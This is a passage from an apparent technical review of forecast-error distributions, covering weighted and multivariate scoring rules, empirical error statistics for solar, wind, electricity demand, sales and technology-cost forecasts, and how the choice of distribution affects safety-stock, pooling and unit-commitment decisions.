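| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Comparing forecasts only on the highest outcomes, such as the top 5%, favours a forecaster who always predicts high values, because it leaves out their false alarms. When Lerch and colleagues scored real forecasts of US inflation only on quarters when inflation was high, all four models appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter. Selecting cases by the forecast avoids this bias, because the forecaster did not know the outcome.

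A proper alternative keeps every case but restricts the range of values over which the score compares the curves. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* is

$$\int w(z)\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz ,$$

where $w(z)$ is, for example, 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The last column of the table uses a threshold of 1.64. The extremist is again far behind, because days without a large outcome count against a forecast that predicted one. A similar version of the log score, the *censored likelihood score*, uses the density above the threshold and only the total probability below it.

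Weighted scores do not always make it easier to tell which forecast has the better tail. If no outcome exceeds the threshold, the forecast with the lighter tail gets the better score, even if the true distribution has a heavy tail. In one of Lerch and colleagues' experiments, with 100 heavy-tailed outcomes, raising the threshold made Diebold-Mariano tests favour the normal distribution more often. The unweighted log score was often at least as good as the weighted scores at telling distributions apart. This is consistent with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, by which the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions is based on their likelihood ratio.

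*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reports that no proper scoring rule can separate the true distribution from every forecast with the wrong tail behaviour, and proves that combining several scores does not help. This is because replacing the tail beyond an extremely high quantile with one of a different type hardly changes the expected score. A good score, however much data it is based on, therefore supports a family within the range where errors have occurred, but not its extrapolation to a one-in-10,000 event.

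### Scores for paths

Scoring each lead separately with the CRPS provides no information about the correlation between leads. A set of scenarios can have the right distribution at every hour and still combine the hours wrongly. The *energy score* extends the CRPS to a whole path:

$$\text{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb E\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert ,$$

where $y$ is the actual path, $X$ and $X'$ are independent scenarios, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all leads. It is easy to estimate from a set of scenarios. But *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) cites several studies in which it depended too much on the accuracy at individual leads and too little on the correlation.

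The *variogram score* compares differences between pairs of leads:

$$\text{VS}(F,y)=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb E|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2 .$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ can emphasise neighbouring leads, and $p$ is often 0.5. For example, with $p=1$ and two leads whose errors are standard normal, the average absolute difference between the errors is 1.13 in scenarios with independent errors and 0.73 in scenarios with a correlation of 0.58. If the actual errors are 1.2 and 0.9, their difference is 0.3, so the independent scenarios score $(0.3-1.13)^2=0.69$ and the correlated scenarios score $(0.3-0.73)^2=0.19$. The correlated scenarios do better on this day, and an average over many days would show whether they generally do.

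If every scenario is three units too high at every lead, the differences between leads stay the same and so does the variogram score. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) gives this as a reason to use several scores together. A constant bias is especially harmful for a battery because the errors accumulate hour after hour.

A user who cares only about the total error over several periods can score the forecast of that total directly. In the earlier four-step example, the square-root rule gave a standard deviation of 2.00 for the total, although the true value was 3.04. For normal errors, this mistake raises the expected CRPS of the total by only 3.5% but the expected quantile loss at 95% by 21%.

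## What do recorded forecast errors look like?

Researchers have applied these measures and tests to forecasts of solar and wind power, electricity demand, product sales and technology costs. Most of the recorded errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, but their skewness and kurtosis vary widely, even between two hours of the same day. Many studies subtract the actual value from the forecast and report excess kurtosis. The figures below are converted so that a positive error still means the outcome exceeded the forecast, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

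### Two solar installations

Errors in a solar power forecast can come from the weather forecast or from the model that turns weather into power. Danner and de Meer separated these two sources of error for a 2.4-kilowatt installation in Colorado and a 6-kilowatt one in Nevada. For each, they trained 200 small neural networks on data from 2016 to 2021 and averaged the results. The networks used the previous day's power output, the height of the sun, the air temperature and the irradiance (the power of sunlight per square metre). The weather data for training came from satellite-based observations.

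They then forecast the days of 2022 twice. First they gave the networks the observed weather for the next 24 hours, as if the weather forecast had been perfect. Then they used real forecasts issued late each evening, local time, from HRRR, a high-resolution weather model for the United States. The table gives errors in watts per kilowatt of peak power.

| | Colorado | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| MAE with observed weather | 28.1 | 28.0 |
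| MAE with forecast weather | 47.3 (+68%) | 31.2 (+11%) |
| Bias with observed weather | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Bias with forecast weather | −18.3 | −6.6 |

The plant models were equally accurate, so the gap between the two sites comes from the weather forecasts. The MAE for irradiance was 39.9 watts per square metre in Colorado and 22.7 in Nevada. HRRR also predicted too much sun at both sites. Across these and seven other US locations, its forecasts were too high by an average of 11.75 watts per square metre. In Nevada, the excess partly offset a plant model that predicted too little power, possibly because the model had less than six months of usable training data. The 11% may therefore understate the effect of the weather forecast there.

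The shape of the errors depended on the hour. With observed weather, the daytime errors were roughly symmetric, with an average absolute skewness of about 0.5. The mean kurtosis was 5.67 in Colorado and 4.87 in Nevada. The irradiance forecasts had much more lopsided errors, with skewness above 1 in the early morning but strongly negative for most of the day, reaching −3.27 in Nevada. The largest daytime errors therefore came mostly in hours with far less sun than forecast, and these are the costly errors for an operator who has promised to deliver the power. The HRRR-based power forecasts showed the same pattern, slightly weaker.

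Nevada had the more accurate irradiance forecasts, but its errors also had the higher kurtosis, 11.66 against 5.23. A likely reason is that clear days are easy to forecast. If most errors are tiny, the large errors on a few cloudy days make up nearly all of the sum of fourth powers used to calculate kurtosis.

### How well the families fitted

Danner and de Meer fitted normal, Student's t and GH distributions to the power errors at each lead and checked the fits with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Cramér-von Mises tests. They published p-values only for Nevada, at leads of 6 to 20 hours. In the table, a lead counts as rejected if either test gave a p-value below 5%.

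| Family | Leads not rejected, out of 15 | Rejected leads |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 10 to 19 |
| Student's t | 13 | 10 and 18 |
| GH | 14 | 7 |

For leads 10 to 19, which run from about 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. local time, every p-value was below 1%, which is strong evidence against a normal distribution. The paper mentions no correction for fitted parameters, but a correction would only make these p-values smaller. Autocorrelation should also matter less than in an hourly series, because each lead has only one error per day, about 330 in all.

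The same missing correction weakens the case for the other two families. Student's t passed at lead 17 with p-values of only 0.076 and 0.085, so a correct test might well reject it. GH has the most parameters and so passes the uncorrected tests most easily. Its one failure, at lead 7, is odd because the normal distribution passed there and is a limiting case of GH. The paper's table also has no Kolmogorov-Smirnov value for GH at that lead, so the optimiser may have failed.

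The Q-Q plots for Nevada are more informative than the p-values. Student's t matched the centre of the distribution but missed the tails, while GH fitted best overall, especially at the later daytime lead times. This makes sense for skewed errors, since Student's t is symmetric.

The correlation of 0.58 between errors at neighbouring leads comes from weather forecasts at the locations of SOLRAD, a US network of irradiance stations, not from the power errors of the two installations. A battery operator at either site would have to measure the correlation there. The study also didn't simulate any decisions, so it doesn't show how much an operator would gain by replacing the normal distribution with GH.

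### Wind power at different leads and scales

Hodge and colleagues compared day-ahead wind forecasts that grid operators had used in seven countries, with 7,370 to 9,504 hourly errors from each country. Their data include errors in forecasts for a whole country, which can't be seen in data from two rooftop-sized installations. The standard deviations below are percentages of installed capacity.

| Region | Capacity (MW) | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
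|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 9,000 | 11.9% | 0.62 | 4.0 |
| Ireland | 1,557 | 8.3% | −0.31 | 6.0 |
| Finland | 102 | 7.5% | about 0 | 6.1 |
| Sweden | 2,899 | 6.0% | 0.73 | 3.8 |
| Denmark | 3,871 | 5.3% | −0.14 | 5.4 |
| Spain | 19,300 | 5.1% | −0.39 | 6.0 |
| Germany | 26,000 | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.6 |

Every kurtosis is above 3, but the skewness is positive for some fleets and negative for others. Larger fleets generally had smaller errors relative to their capacity, because errors at distant turbines partly cancel. Texas is an exception, which Hodge and colleagues attribute to most of its turbines standing in a narrow corridor in the north-west of the state. Kurtosis did not fall with fleet size in the same way. Germany had the largest fleet and the highest kurtosis.

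Some of the kurtosis may come from pooling errors with different spreads, because each series mixes forecasts made at different lead times. Lead times in the Irish series range from 6 to 144 hours.

Forecasts made an hour ahead were much more accurate, with error standard deviations of 1.3% of capacity in Spain and 1.2% in Germany. From the longer lead to this one, kurtosis rose from 6.0 to 23.2 in Spain but barely changed in Germany, from 6.6 to 6.7. Hodge and colleagues conclude that kurtosis is much higher an hour ahead, but only these two countries have figures for both leads. A third hour-ahead series, from a single wind farm in Colorado, had a kurtosis of 20.6. Its largest errors probably occurred when operators cut the farm's output, so they are weak evidence about the forecasts.

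Some support comes from an earlier study of one solar site, cited by Danner and de Meer, in which kurtosis fell as the lead grew from 1 to 24 hours, although that study assumed perfect weather forecasts. Higher kurtosis does not mean larger errors. In Spain, an error of four standard deviations was about 21% of capacity a day ahead and only 5% an hour ahead.

Hodge and colleagues fitted the hyperbolic distribution, the GH subfamily with $\lambda=1$, by maximum likelihood. For Sweden, the fitted cumulative curve nearly matches the recorded one. They judged the fit from plots and gave no test statistic.

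*Wind Power Forecasting Error Frequency Analyses for Operational Power System Studies* (Florita, Hodge and Milligan, 2012) formally tested the hyperbolic distribution, but on simulated errors. Weather models supplied both the "actual" wind power and the day-ahead forecasts for more than 30,000 sites in the western United States from 2004 to 2006. At a typical 30-megawatt site, the errors had a standard deviation of 26% of capacity and a kurtosis of 5.2. For a typical balancing area, a region in which one operator matches supply to demand, the kurtosis was 5.1 and the standard deviation about 14%, if the paper's percentage bias is a share of capacity. Combining many sites nearly halved the relative spread but left the tails almost as heavy. The central limit theorem has little effect here because a misplaced weather front causes errors at many sites at once.

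Florita and colleagues used a Cramér-von Mises test whose critical values were made for hyperbolic distributions with fitted parameters, which avoids the usual fault of treating them as known. The distribution passed at the 5% level for every balancing area and every site they selected. Passing despite autocorrelation in the errors also supports the distribution. But they report only whether each test was passed, not the p-values or the number of errors tested.

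They then created more realistic errors for studies of future power grids, and set both bias and skewness to zero because they saw no physical reason for either. Zero skewness is doubtful, because the recorded skewness was 0.6 in Texas and 0.7 in Sweden, and the limits on a wind farm's output are a physical reason for it to be skewed.

### Errors near a limit

Bruninx, Delarue and D'haeseleer (2013) measured the effect of these limits in *Statistical description of the error on wind power forecasts*. They used more than 230,000 pairs of forecasts and outcomes from 2006 to 2012, published by the German grid operator 50Hertz, with forecasts made up to 24 hours ahead. They grouped the errors by forecast power, in steps of 2.5% of capacity. Skewness was positive for low forecasts and negative for high ones, reaching 5.1 and −4.7. Kurtosis ranged from 2.9 to 55.6, but was at most 10.2 when the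 lowest and highest groups were excluded.

Within each group, Bruninx and colleagues compared the normal, beta and stable distributions by summing the squared gaps between the fitted curve and the histogram. They report that the stable distribution improved on the normal by 137% and on the beta by 567%, which appears to mean that the normal's total was about 2.4 times the stable distribution's and the beta's about 6.7 times. They conclude that the errors come from a stable process.

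The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Wind power has fixed limits, so its forecast errors can't follow a non-normal stable distribution. The comparison used the same data for fitting and scoring, with no penalty for the stable distribution's extra parameters. Squared gaps in a histogram also depend mostly on the centre, where the bars are tall, so they provide little information about the tails. The fitted tail index drops from 1.86 for forecasts just below 40% of capacity to 1.31 for those just above, with no obvious physical cause. The skewness figures don't depend on any of these choices and are the more useful result.

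Limits also affect forecast errors outside the energy sector. *Post-processing Probabilistic Forecasts of the Solar Wind by Data Mining Similar Scenarios* (2026) covers forecasts of the speed of the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun. The speed is very unlikely to be much below 200 kilometres per second, so if a forecast of 200 is far off, it is almost certainly too low. The method collects the errors made in similar past situations and fits a skewed distribution with separate parameters for bias, scale and asymmetry. It keeps past solar eruptions in the data, so the fitted distribution can account for the chance of another.

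### Electricity demand and the time of day

Forecast errors for total electricity demand in a large region are not normally distributed either, even though demand stays far from any limit. *Short-Term Load Forecasting Error Distributions and Implications for Renewable Integration Studies* (Hodge, Lew and Milligan, 2013) analysed a year of hourly forecasts from the grid operators of California and New York. Average demand in 2010 was about 26,200 MW in California and 18,700 MW in New York.

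| Forecast | Bias (MW) | Standard deviation (MW) | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, one day ahead | 85 | 851 | −0.44 | 3.9 |
| California, two days ahead | 182 | 880 | −0.03 | 4.5 |
| New York, one day ahead | 447 | 665 | −0.38 | 6.8 |

All three sets of forecasts were too low on average. In New York, this bias accounts for 31% of the squared RMSE. Adding 447 MW to every forecast would have reduced the RMSE from 802 to 665 MW, and is simpler than changing the distribution.

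The bias also depended on the hour and the season. California's forecasts tended to be too low as demand rose in the morning, especially in summer, and on winter evenings. They tended to be too high late on summer nights. An operator could remove the average error for each hour and month before fitting a distribution.

A Shapiro-Wilk test rejected the normal distribution for all three sets, even at a significance level of one in a million. With a year of hourly data, the test can reject normality this strongly even when the departure is small, and autocorrelation exaggerates the significance. The Q-Q plots are better evidence because they show clearly heavier tails than a normal distribution has. Hodge and colleagues, again judging by eye, found that the hyperbolic distribution followed the recorded day-ahead errors closely in California and less closely in New York.

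In *Adaptability verification and application of the t-distribution in short-term load forecasting*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2014) compared several families for Chinese demand forecasts and chose a different one, Student's t, which they checked across months, periods and locations. The difference may matter less than it seems, because the two families can give similar quantiles over the range that a year of errors covers.

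Machine-learning forecasts of demand show some of the same patterns. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested large neural networks, already trained on many different time series, as forecasters of demand in local electricity grids. The networks outperformed the simpler methods they were compared with. Their accuracy still depended on the time of day, but forecasts four days ahead were not much worse than forecasts one day ahead.

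In California too, the standard deviation was only 3% higher at two days ahead than at one. Errors in Danner and de Meer's irradiance forecasts did not grow substantially on the second day, but German wind errors were almost four times as large a day ahead as an hour ahead. The assumption that uncertainty grows steadily with lead time can therefore be badly wrong beyond the first day.

The neural networks' scores were also skewed, with a median well below the mean. The study used the Winkler score, which adds the width of a prediction interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it. Most outcomes incur no penalty and a few incur a large one, so the scores would be skewed even if the errors were normally distributed. The result therefore shows that a few forecasts account for much of the average score, but not that the errors have heavy tails.

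### Fitting errors and forecasting errors

All these studies should rely on errors from data that was not used to fit the forecasting model. Errors on the fitting data are easier to obtain but can look quite different. Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling distributions of post-sample forecasting errors*, compared the two kinds and found large discrepancies. According to a later review of this and related work, a method's accuracy during fitting had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with its accuracy one to three periods ahead.

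Barrow and Kourentzes (2016) included that review in *Distributions of forecasting errors of forecast combinations*, a study of product sales. They asked whether combining several forecasts gives errors better suited to setting safety stocks, which companies often calculate by assuming unbiased, normally distributed errors. Their data were 229 weekly sales series from a British manufacturer of household and personal care products. They used 104 weeks to fit each method and 69 to test it, forecasting one, three and five weeks ahead.

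The individual methods ranged from repeating the last observed value to exponential smoothing and autoregressive models. Barrow and Kourentzes combined them in many ways, from a simple average or median to weights based on past errors. On average, the combined forecasts required less safety stock than the individual ones. Their errors also changed less between the fitting and test periods. The empirical distribution of the fitting errors approximated the distribution of later errors well for combined forecasts, but not for individual ones.

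Averaging forecasts helps partly because the error of the average forecast is the average of the individual errors. If two unbiased methods have the same standard deviation and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces the standard deviation by 5%. Averaging also halves an extreme error that only one of them makes. It is less effective against extreme errors that come from demand itself. If a supermarket runs a promotion that none of the methods anticipated, they all miss the extra sales and averaging doesn't help.

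The results come from a single manufacturer, and none of its series showed seasonality. The 69-week test period contains, on average, less than one error per product beyond the 99% quantile, so the study is more informative about ordinary safety stocks than about very high service levels.

### Where the normal distribution fits

Some recorded errors nearly follow a normal distribution. In Danner and de Meer's data, air temperature forecast errors were almost normal at every lead, although the Colorado forecasts were about 4 °C too warm. A user there would need to correct the bias but could keep the normal distribution. In Nevada, the tests did not reject the normal distribution for power errors at leads 6 to 9 and 20, which fall in the early morning and evening. At lead 8, all three families fitted well.

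Wind power errors can also be nearly normal when the forecast is far from both zero and full capacity. In two of Bruninx and colleagues' groups, with forecasts of about 51% and 66% of capacity, the best-fitting stable distribution was the normal. The errors in those groups had a kurtosis of 3.7 and 3.1, respectively.

Other forecast errors depart only modestly from a normal distribution. California's day-ahead demand errors have a kurtosis of 3.9. A Student's t distribution with this kurtosis has about 10.5 degrees of freedom, and its 99% quantile is only 6% above that of a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. This calculation ignores the errors' negative skewness, which makes large positive errors rarer than under the t distribution.

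### When normal changes produce Student's t errors

Errors can follow Student's t even if every underlying change is normal. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive this for forecasts of technology costs and test it on historical data. They assume that the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a constant trend $\mu$ plus a normal shock $n$ with standard deviation $K$. The forecaster estimates the trend as $\hat\mu$, the average of the last $m$ yearly changes, and extends it $\tau$ years ahead. The error is then

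$$e=\tau(\mu-\hat\mu)+\sum_{i=1}^{\tau}n_i .$$

The first term comes from misjudging the trend and the second from future shocks. The variance of the error has the same form as in Prak and colleagues' safety-stock calculation:

$$\operatorname{Var}(e)=K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

With $m=5$, the standard deviation is about $1.1K$ one year ahead and $10K$ twenty years ahead. If the forecaster knew the trend exactly, the twenty-year figure would be $4.5K$.

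The forecaster doesn't know $K$ either and has to estimate it from the same few changes. Dividing a normal error by an estimated standard deviation gives Student's t, so

$$\frac{e}{\hat K\sqrt{\tau+\tau^2/m}}$$

follows Student's t with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. When the five changes happen to be unusually similar, $\hat K$ is too small and an ordinary error looks extreme. Prak and colleagues replaced the normal quantile for the same reason.

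The rescaled errors should have this distribution for every technology and lead time, so Farmer and Lafond could pool many short records. They used 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, as if from successive dates in the past, and based each on five yearly changes in cost.

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the model predicted. Letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next corrected this. The best fit had a carry-over of 0.63, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between successive yearly changes. With this value, the errors grew over time as the model predicted, and the rescaled errors were close to the predicted Student's t distribution.

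To test the agreement, they simulated the whole dataset 10,000 times, repeated every forecast and measured how far the distribution of rescaled errors was from Student's t. Unlike a standard test, this method accounts for the short records and the overlap between forecasts. The p-values for three measures of distance were between 0.16 and 0.21, but fell to between 0.001 and 0.011 with a carry-over of 0.25.

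The test is still somewhat generous, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the size of the same errors, whereas the average of the estimates from individual technologies was 0.25. They also think it unlikely that one value is right for every technology. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence of bias, with costs falling more slowly than forecast.

Farmer and Lafond also looked for heavy tails in the yearly shocks and found little evidence of them. In simulations, heavy-tailed shocks increased the errors mainly at short leads, but the simple model underestimated the errors at long leads too. The heavy tails of the rescaled errors thus seem to come mostly from estimating the spread from only five yearly changes, and they largely disappear with more data. The 99% quantile of Student's t is 3.75 for five yearly changes and 2.45 for 33, against 2.33 for the normal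 distribution. When they forecast the price of solar modules from 33 yearly changes, they used a normal distribution for its logarithm. An analyst who finds heavy tails in standardised errors should therefore check how many observations went into each standard deviation before attributing the tails to the outcomes.

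## When does the choice of distribution change the decision?

Statistical tests can reject the normal distribution decisively even when it gives almost the right buffer. Suppose a planner knows that the bias is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and assumes the forecast errors are normal. The errors actually follow a Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, whose kurtosis is infinite. The right buffers are then the standard t quantiles multiplied by the scale, $\sqrt{(4-2)/4}\approx0.71$.

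| Critical ratio | Normal buffer | Right buffer | Intended shortage rate | Actual shortage rate | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 20% | 15% | 1.8% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.51 | 5% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| 97.5% | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.65 | 1% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 5.07 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 47% |

Below about 97.5%, the normal buffer is larger than necessary, because most errors under the t distribution are smaller than normal errors with the same standard deviation. Above 97.5%, the normal buffer is too small, because the buffer has to cover some of the rare large errors.

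The last column gives the increase in the newsvendor's expected cost. It is small up to 99% because the cost curve is flat around its lowest point. Near the best buffer $b^*$, the extra cost is approximately

$$C(b)-C(b^*)\approx\tfrac12\,(c_u+c_o)\,f(b^*)\,(b-b^*)^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the density of the errors. Halving the mistake in the buffer therefore reduces the extra cost by three quarters. At 99%, with a surplus cost of 1 and a shortage cost of 99, the density is 0.012 and the buffer is 0.32 too small, which gives an extra cost of about 0.06 on a minimum of 3.69. At 99.9% the buffer is almost 2 too small, and the curve is no longer flat over that distance.

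Choosing the heavier-tailed distribution to be safe can raise the expected cost by a similar amount. If the errors are normal and the planner holds a buffer based on the t distribution, the expected cost is 4% too high at 99% and 51% too high at 99.9%.

Even when the buffer is nearly right, the planner may misjudge how well it will perform. At 99%, the normal distribution predicts an expected cost of 2.67, but the actual cost is 3.77. The expected shortage is more than four times the prediction, which matters to a company that has promised its customers a fill rate. A flat cost curve doesn't help a grid operator who has to keep the shortage rate below 0.1%, because a buffer based on the normal distribution fails six times as often as the rule allows.

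Skewness can matter at much lower service levels. Forecasts A and B have skewed errors that mirror each other, both with a standard deviation of 1, so a planner who assumes normal errors holds a buffer of 1.64 for either at a critical ratio of 95%. Compared with the best buffer for each forecast, this costs 2% more for A and 69% more for B. B's errors never exceed 1, so the last 0.64 of its buffer is never needed.

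### The case for using only the mean and standard deviation

Inventory researchers have argued for decades about whether the shape of the demand distribution matters. In *Sensitivity to Distributions in Inventory Systems*, Naddor (1978) calculated the best decisions for a company that restocks to a level $S$ when its stock falls to a lower level $s$. He varied the distribution of demand, the cost of shortages and the replenishment time. In many cases, the best decisions seemed to depend on the mean and standard deviation of demand but not on the shape of its distribution. Heuts, van Lieshout and Baken (1986) cite him as concluding that the shape has a negligible effect, which is a stronger claim than the one in his summary.

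This is partly because such a company also pays for placing orders and holding stock. The shape of demand during the replenishment time significantly affects the reorder level, the risk of running out and the expected lost sales, but shortages are usually a small part of the total cost. If they make up 5% of it, misjudging their cost by 40% changes the total by only 2%.

A large error in the safety stock can therefore add little to the cost. *Robustness of the normal approximation of lead-time demand in a distribution setting* (1997) describes earlier criticism that the normal approximation can cause serious errors in safety stock. In the example above, the normal buffer at 80% is 26% too large but adds less than 2% to the cost.

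The choice of distribution also matters less when a decision is repeated than when it is made once. Khokhlov (2026), in *Multi-period Newsvendor Model*, simulated ten years of production at a clothing manufacturer that plans a new batch every seven working days. One of its two products sells steadily and the other has no orders on about 40% of days. Khokhlov planned the batches using a uniform, a triangular or a log-normal distribution of daily demand, and simulated sales from each of the three. (A log-normal variable is positive and skewed to the right, and its logarithm is normal.) His proposed rule reduces the next batch by the amount of stock expected to be left over. For the steady product, using the wrong distribution with this rule never reduced the average monthly profit by more than 2%.

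The classic newsvendor rule ignores leftover stock. Under this rule, the monthly profit on the irregular product fell from about 10,200 to a loss of 30,200 when Khokhlov planned with a uniform distribution but demand was triangular. The main cause was the wrong mean, although Khokhlov treats the result as a lack of robustness to the wrong distribution. His uniform distribution has an average demand of 42.5 units a day, while the triangular and log-normal distributions average 29. The rule ordered 280 units every seven days, but customers bought only about 203, so the surplus grew by about 77 units each time.

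Khokhlov's rule corrects such mistakes at the next order, which is a good reason to use it. But his test changes the mean and standard deviation along with the shape, so it cannot show how much the shape alone matters. In some of the simulations, using a wrong distribution earned slightly more than using the right one, so differences of a few percent are weak evidence about which distribution to choose.

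### Demand that varies by more than its mean

*A Note on the Inventory Management of High Risk Items* (Gallego, Katircioglu and Ramachandran, 2002) better isolates the effect of a distribution's shape by comparing orders based on distributions with the same mean and standard deviation. It focuses on products with a high *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean. According to the paper, parts with a ratio above 2 are common in semiconductor manufacturing.

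In the main example, a product costs \$100, sells for \$200 and brings in \$25 if left over, and each missed sale costs a further \$10 in goodwill. The critical ratio is therefore only 59%. Average demand is 100 units. The table gives the expected profit in dollars when demand is log-normal.

| Standard deviation | Order assuming normal demand | Order assuming log-normal demand | Profit from the normal order | Profit from the log-normal order |
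|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 107 | 103 | 7,828 | 7,850 |
| 100 | 124 | 86 | 3,525 | 4,116 |
| 200 | 148 | 61 | −474 | 1,806 |
| 300 | 172 | 45 | −3,319 | 861 |

Choosing the wrong distribution family reduces profit by 0.3% when the standard deviation is 30, which supports Naddor, but by 14% when it is 100. At larger standard deviations, it turns a profit into a loss.

As uncertainty grows, the best order rises under one family and falls under the other. A normal distribution is symmetric, so any order above the mean rises with the standard deviation. But demand can't be negative. If its mean stays at 100 while its spread grows, a few weeks of very high demand must balance many weeks with almost no sales, and the seller should stock less. The normal distribution can't represent this pattern, and with a standard deviation of 200 it gives negative demand a probability of 31%.

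A distribution family can help without being exactly right. When Gallego and colleagues tested the same orders on demand from a gamma distribution, another skewed family for positive quantities, the log-normal order at a standard deviation of 200 lost \$115 and the normal order lost \$2,656. The error from assuming a normal distribution changes direction at high service levels, as it did for Student's t. To meet log-normal demand with this standard deviation in 75% of periods, a seller needs 105 units, while the normal assumption gives 235. To meet it in 98% of periods, the seller needs 605 units, while the normal assumption gives 511.

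Gallego and colleagues also give the real example of a semiconductor product with average weekly sales of 207 units and a standard deviation of 459. Customers ordered fewer than 100 units in almost three quarters of the weeks. Each unit costs \$5, sells for \$10 and is worth \$3 if left over. Under the normal assumption, the best order is 467 units, which would lose \$291 on average if future demand resembled past demand. A log-normal distribution gives an order of 181 units and an expected profit of \$29. The empirical distribution gives 100 units and \$63, but the comparison favors it because Gallego and colleagues used the same weeks to choose the order and evaluate it.

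### Combining stock from several locations

The distribution can also affect whether a company should serve several shops from one warehouse. Combining independent demands lets a surplus in one place cover a shortage in another. If demand is normally distributed, the surpluses and shortages from $n$ separate stocks cost $\sqrt n$ times as much as those from a combined stock.

Bimpikis and Markakis, in *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, derive the corresponding rule for stable distributions with a tail index $a$ between 1 and 2. The spread of the total grows as $n^{1/a}$, so the combined stock costs $n^{1/a}$ times as much as a single location. Without pooling, the cost is $n$ times that of a single location. The ratio is

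$$\frac{n}{n^{1/a}}=n^{1-1/a}.$$

For ten locations it is 3.2 with normal demand ($a=2$) and 2.2 with $a=1.5$. As $a$ approaches 1, the benefit disappears.

Heavy tails reduce the benefit of combining stocks even when the variance is finite, as it is for real demand. In simulations with 50 locations, Bimpikis and Markakis compared three demand distributions with equal variances. Separate stocks cost 7.1 times as much as a combined one when demand was normal, 6.2 times when it was exponential and 3.7 times when it was log-normal, so the standard deviation alone was not enough to estimate the benefit.

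The decision may still be the same. Pooling removes 86% of the cost if the ratio is 7.1 and 73% if it is 3.7. The company should pool in both cases unless serving everyone from one place makes deliveries much more expensive. The choice of distribution family changes the decision if the extra delivery cost falls between the two estimates of the saving.

Bimpikis and Markakis examined a year's sales of 626 similar shoes at a North American retailer to show that heavy tails occur in practice. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the normal and exponential distributions but not a power law with a tail index of about 1.4. These figures describe how sales differ between products, so they are a reasonable guide to forecast errors for a new shoe the retailer knows nothing about. If the retailer can tell a likely bestseller from a niche product, its errors will have a different distribution, perhaps with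 much lighter tails.

### Which error statistics matter for power plants?

Large forecast errors are disproportionately expensive for grid operators, who have to choose in advance which power stations to start, a task known as *unit commitment*. If wind power turns out 500 MW lower than forecast, an operator may have to replace a cheap, slow-starting coal plant with an expensive, fast-starting gas plant. If it is 1 MW lower, the plants already running can make up the difference.

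In *Impact of Wind Forecast Error Statistics Upon Unit Commitment*, Lowery and O'Malley (2012) varied the error statistics given to a scheduling model. Including the variance had the largest individual effect on the operation of the system, but system cost was lowest when the model was also given the skewness and kurtosis, which describe the shape of the distribution. They caution that studies of other power systems are needed before generalising the result.

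Their method is described in Lowery and O'Malley, in *Wind Power Scenario Tree Tool*. The scheduling model receives a small tree of possible futures, each with a probability and a path of wind power and demand. For every time step, an optimiser adjusts the values and probabilities until their statistics are close to the targets. It minimises

$$\sum_k w_k\,(m_k-M_k)^2 ,$$

where $M_k$ is the target for a statistic, $m_k$ is its value in the tree and $w_k$ is its weight. The statistics are the mean, variance, skewness, kurtosis and the first four autocorrelations. The tool can change one of them while keeping the others close to their targets, for example by reversing the sign of the skewness.

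A tree built without the autocorrelations has the right distribution for every hour, but its individual paths fluctuate much more than real wind power. Lowery and O'Malley conclude that such paths provide no useful information.

The experiment tests moments, so it provides little evidence about the choice between families with similar moments. A handful of scenarios can match a kurtosis of 6 without resembling either a Student's t or a GH distribution, and they cannot represent an error that occurs once in a thousand hours. If a scheduling model uses only a few scenarios, the choice of family affects the schedule mainly through the moments that the scenario tree preserves.

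### How the replenishment time changes the answer

Trapero, Cardós and Kourentzes (2018), in *Empirical safety stock estimation based on kernel and GARCH models*, compared methods that better describe the shape of the forecast error distribution with methods that better describe its changing spread. They used the 229 household and personal care products that Barrow and Kourentzes had studied, with 173 weeks of sales for each. Exponential smoothing, which gives recent sales more weight than old ones, provided the point forecasts. They calculated the safety stock from a kernel estimate, the empirical quantile, or a normal distribution whose variance followed a GARCH model or a smoothed average of past squared errors. They tested the methods on the last 30% of the weeks.

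With a replenishment time of one week, the kernel estimate came closest to the service targets of 85%, 95% and 99%. At 99%, it also left the least unmet demand but required more stock. With a replenishment time of four weeks, GARCH with normal errors came closest to the targets and required a similar amount of stock to the other methods.

Tests on the errors suggest a reason. The table's first row gives the share of products for which a test of skewness and kurtosis rejected the normal distribution, and the second gives the share for which a test on squared errors found a changing spread.

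| Replenishment time | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution rejected | 88% | 82% | 75% | 69% |
| Constant spread rejected | 28% | 92% | 99% | 99% |

Totals over more weeks are closer to normally distributed, but most products still fail the test at four weeks. The second row is less informative because successive four-week errors overlap, which makes their squares correlated even when the spread of the weekly errors never changes. Trapero and colleagues mention this overlap as a possible cause.

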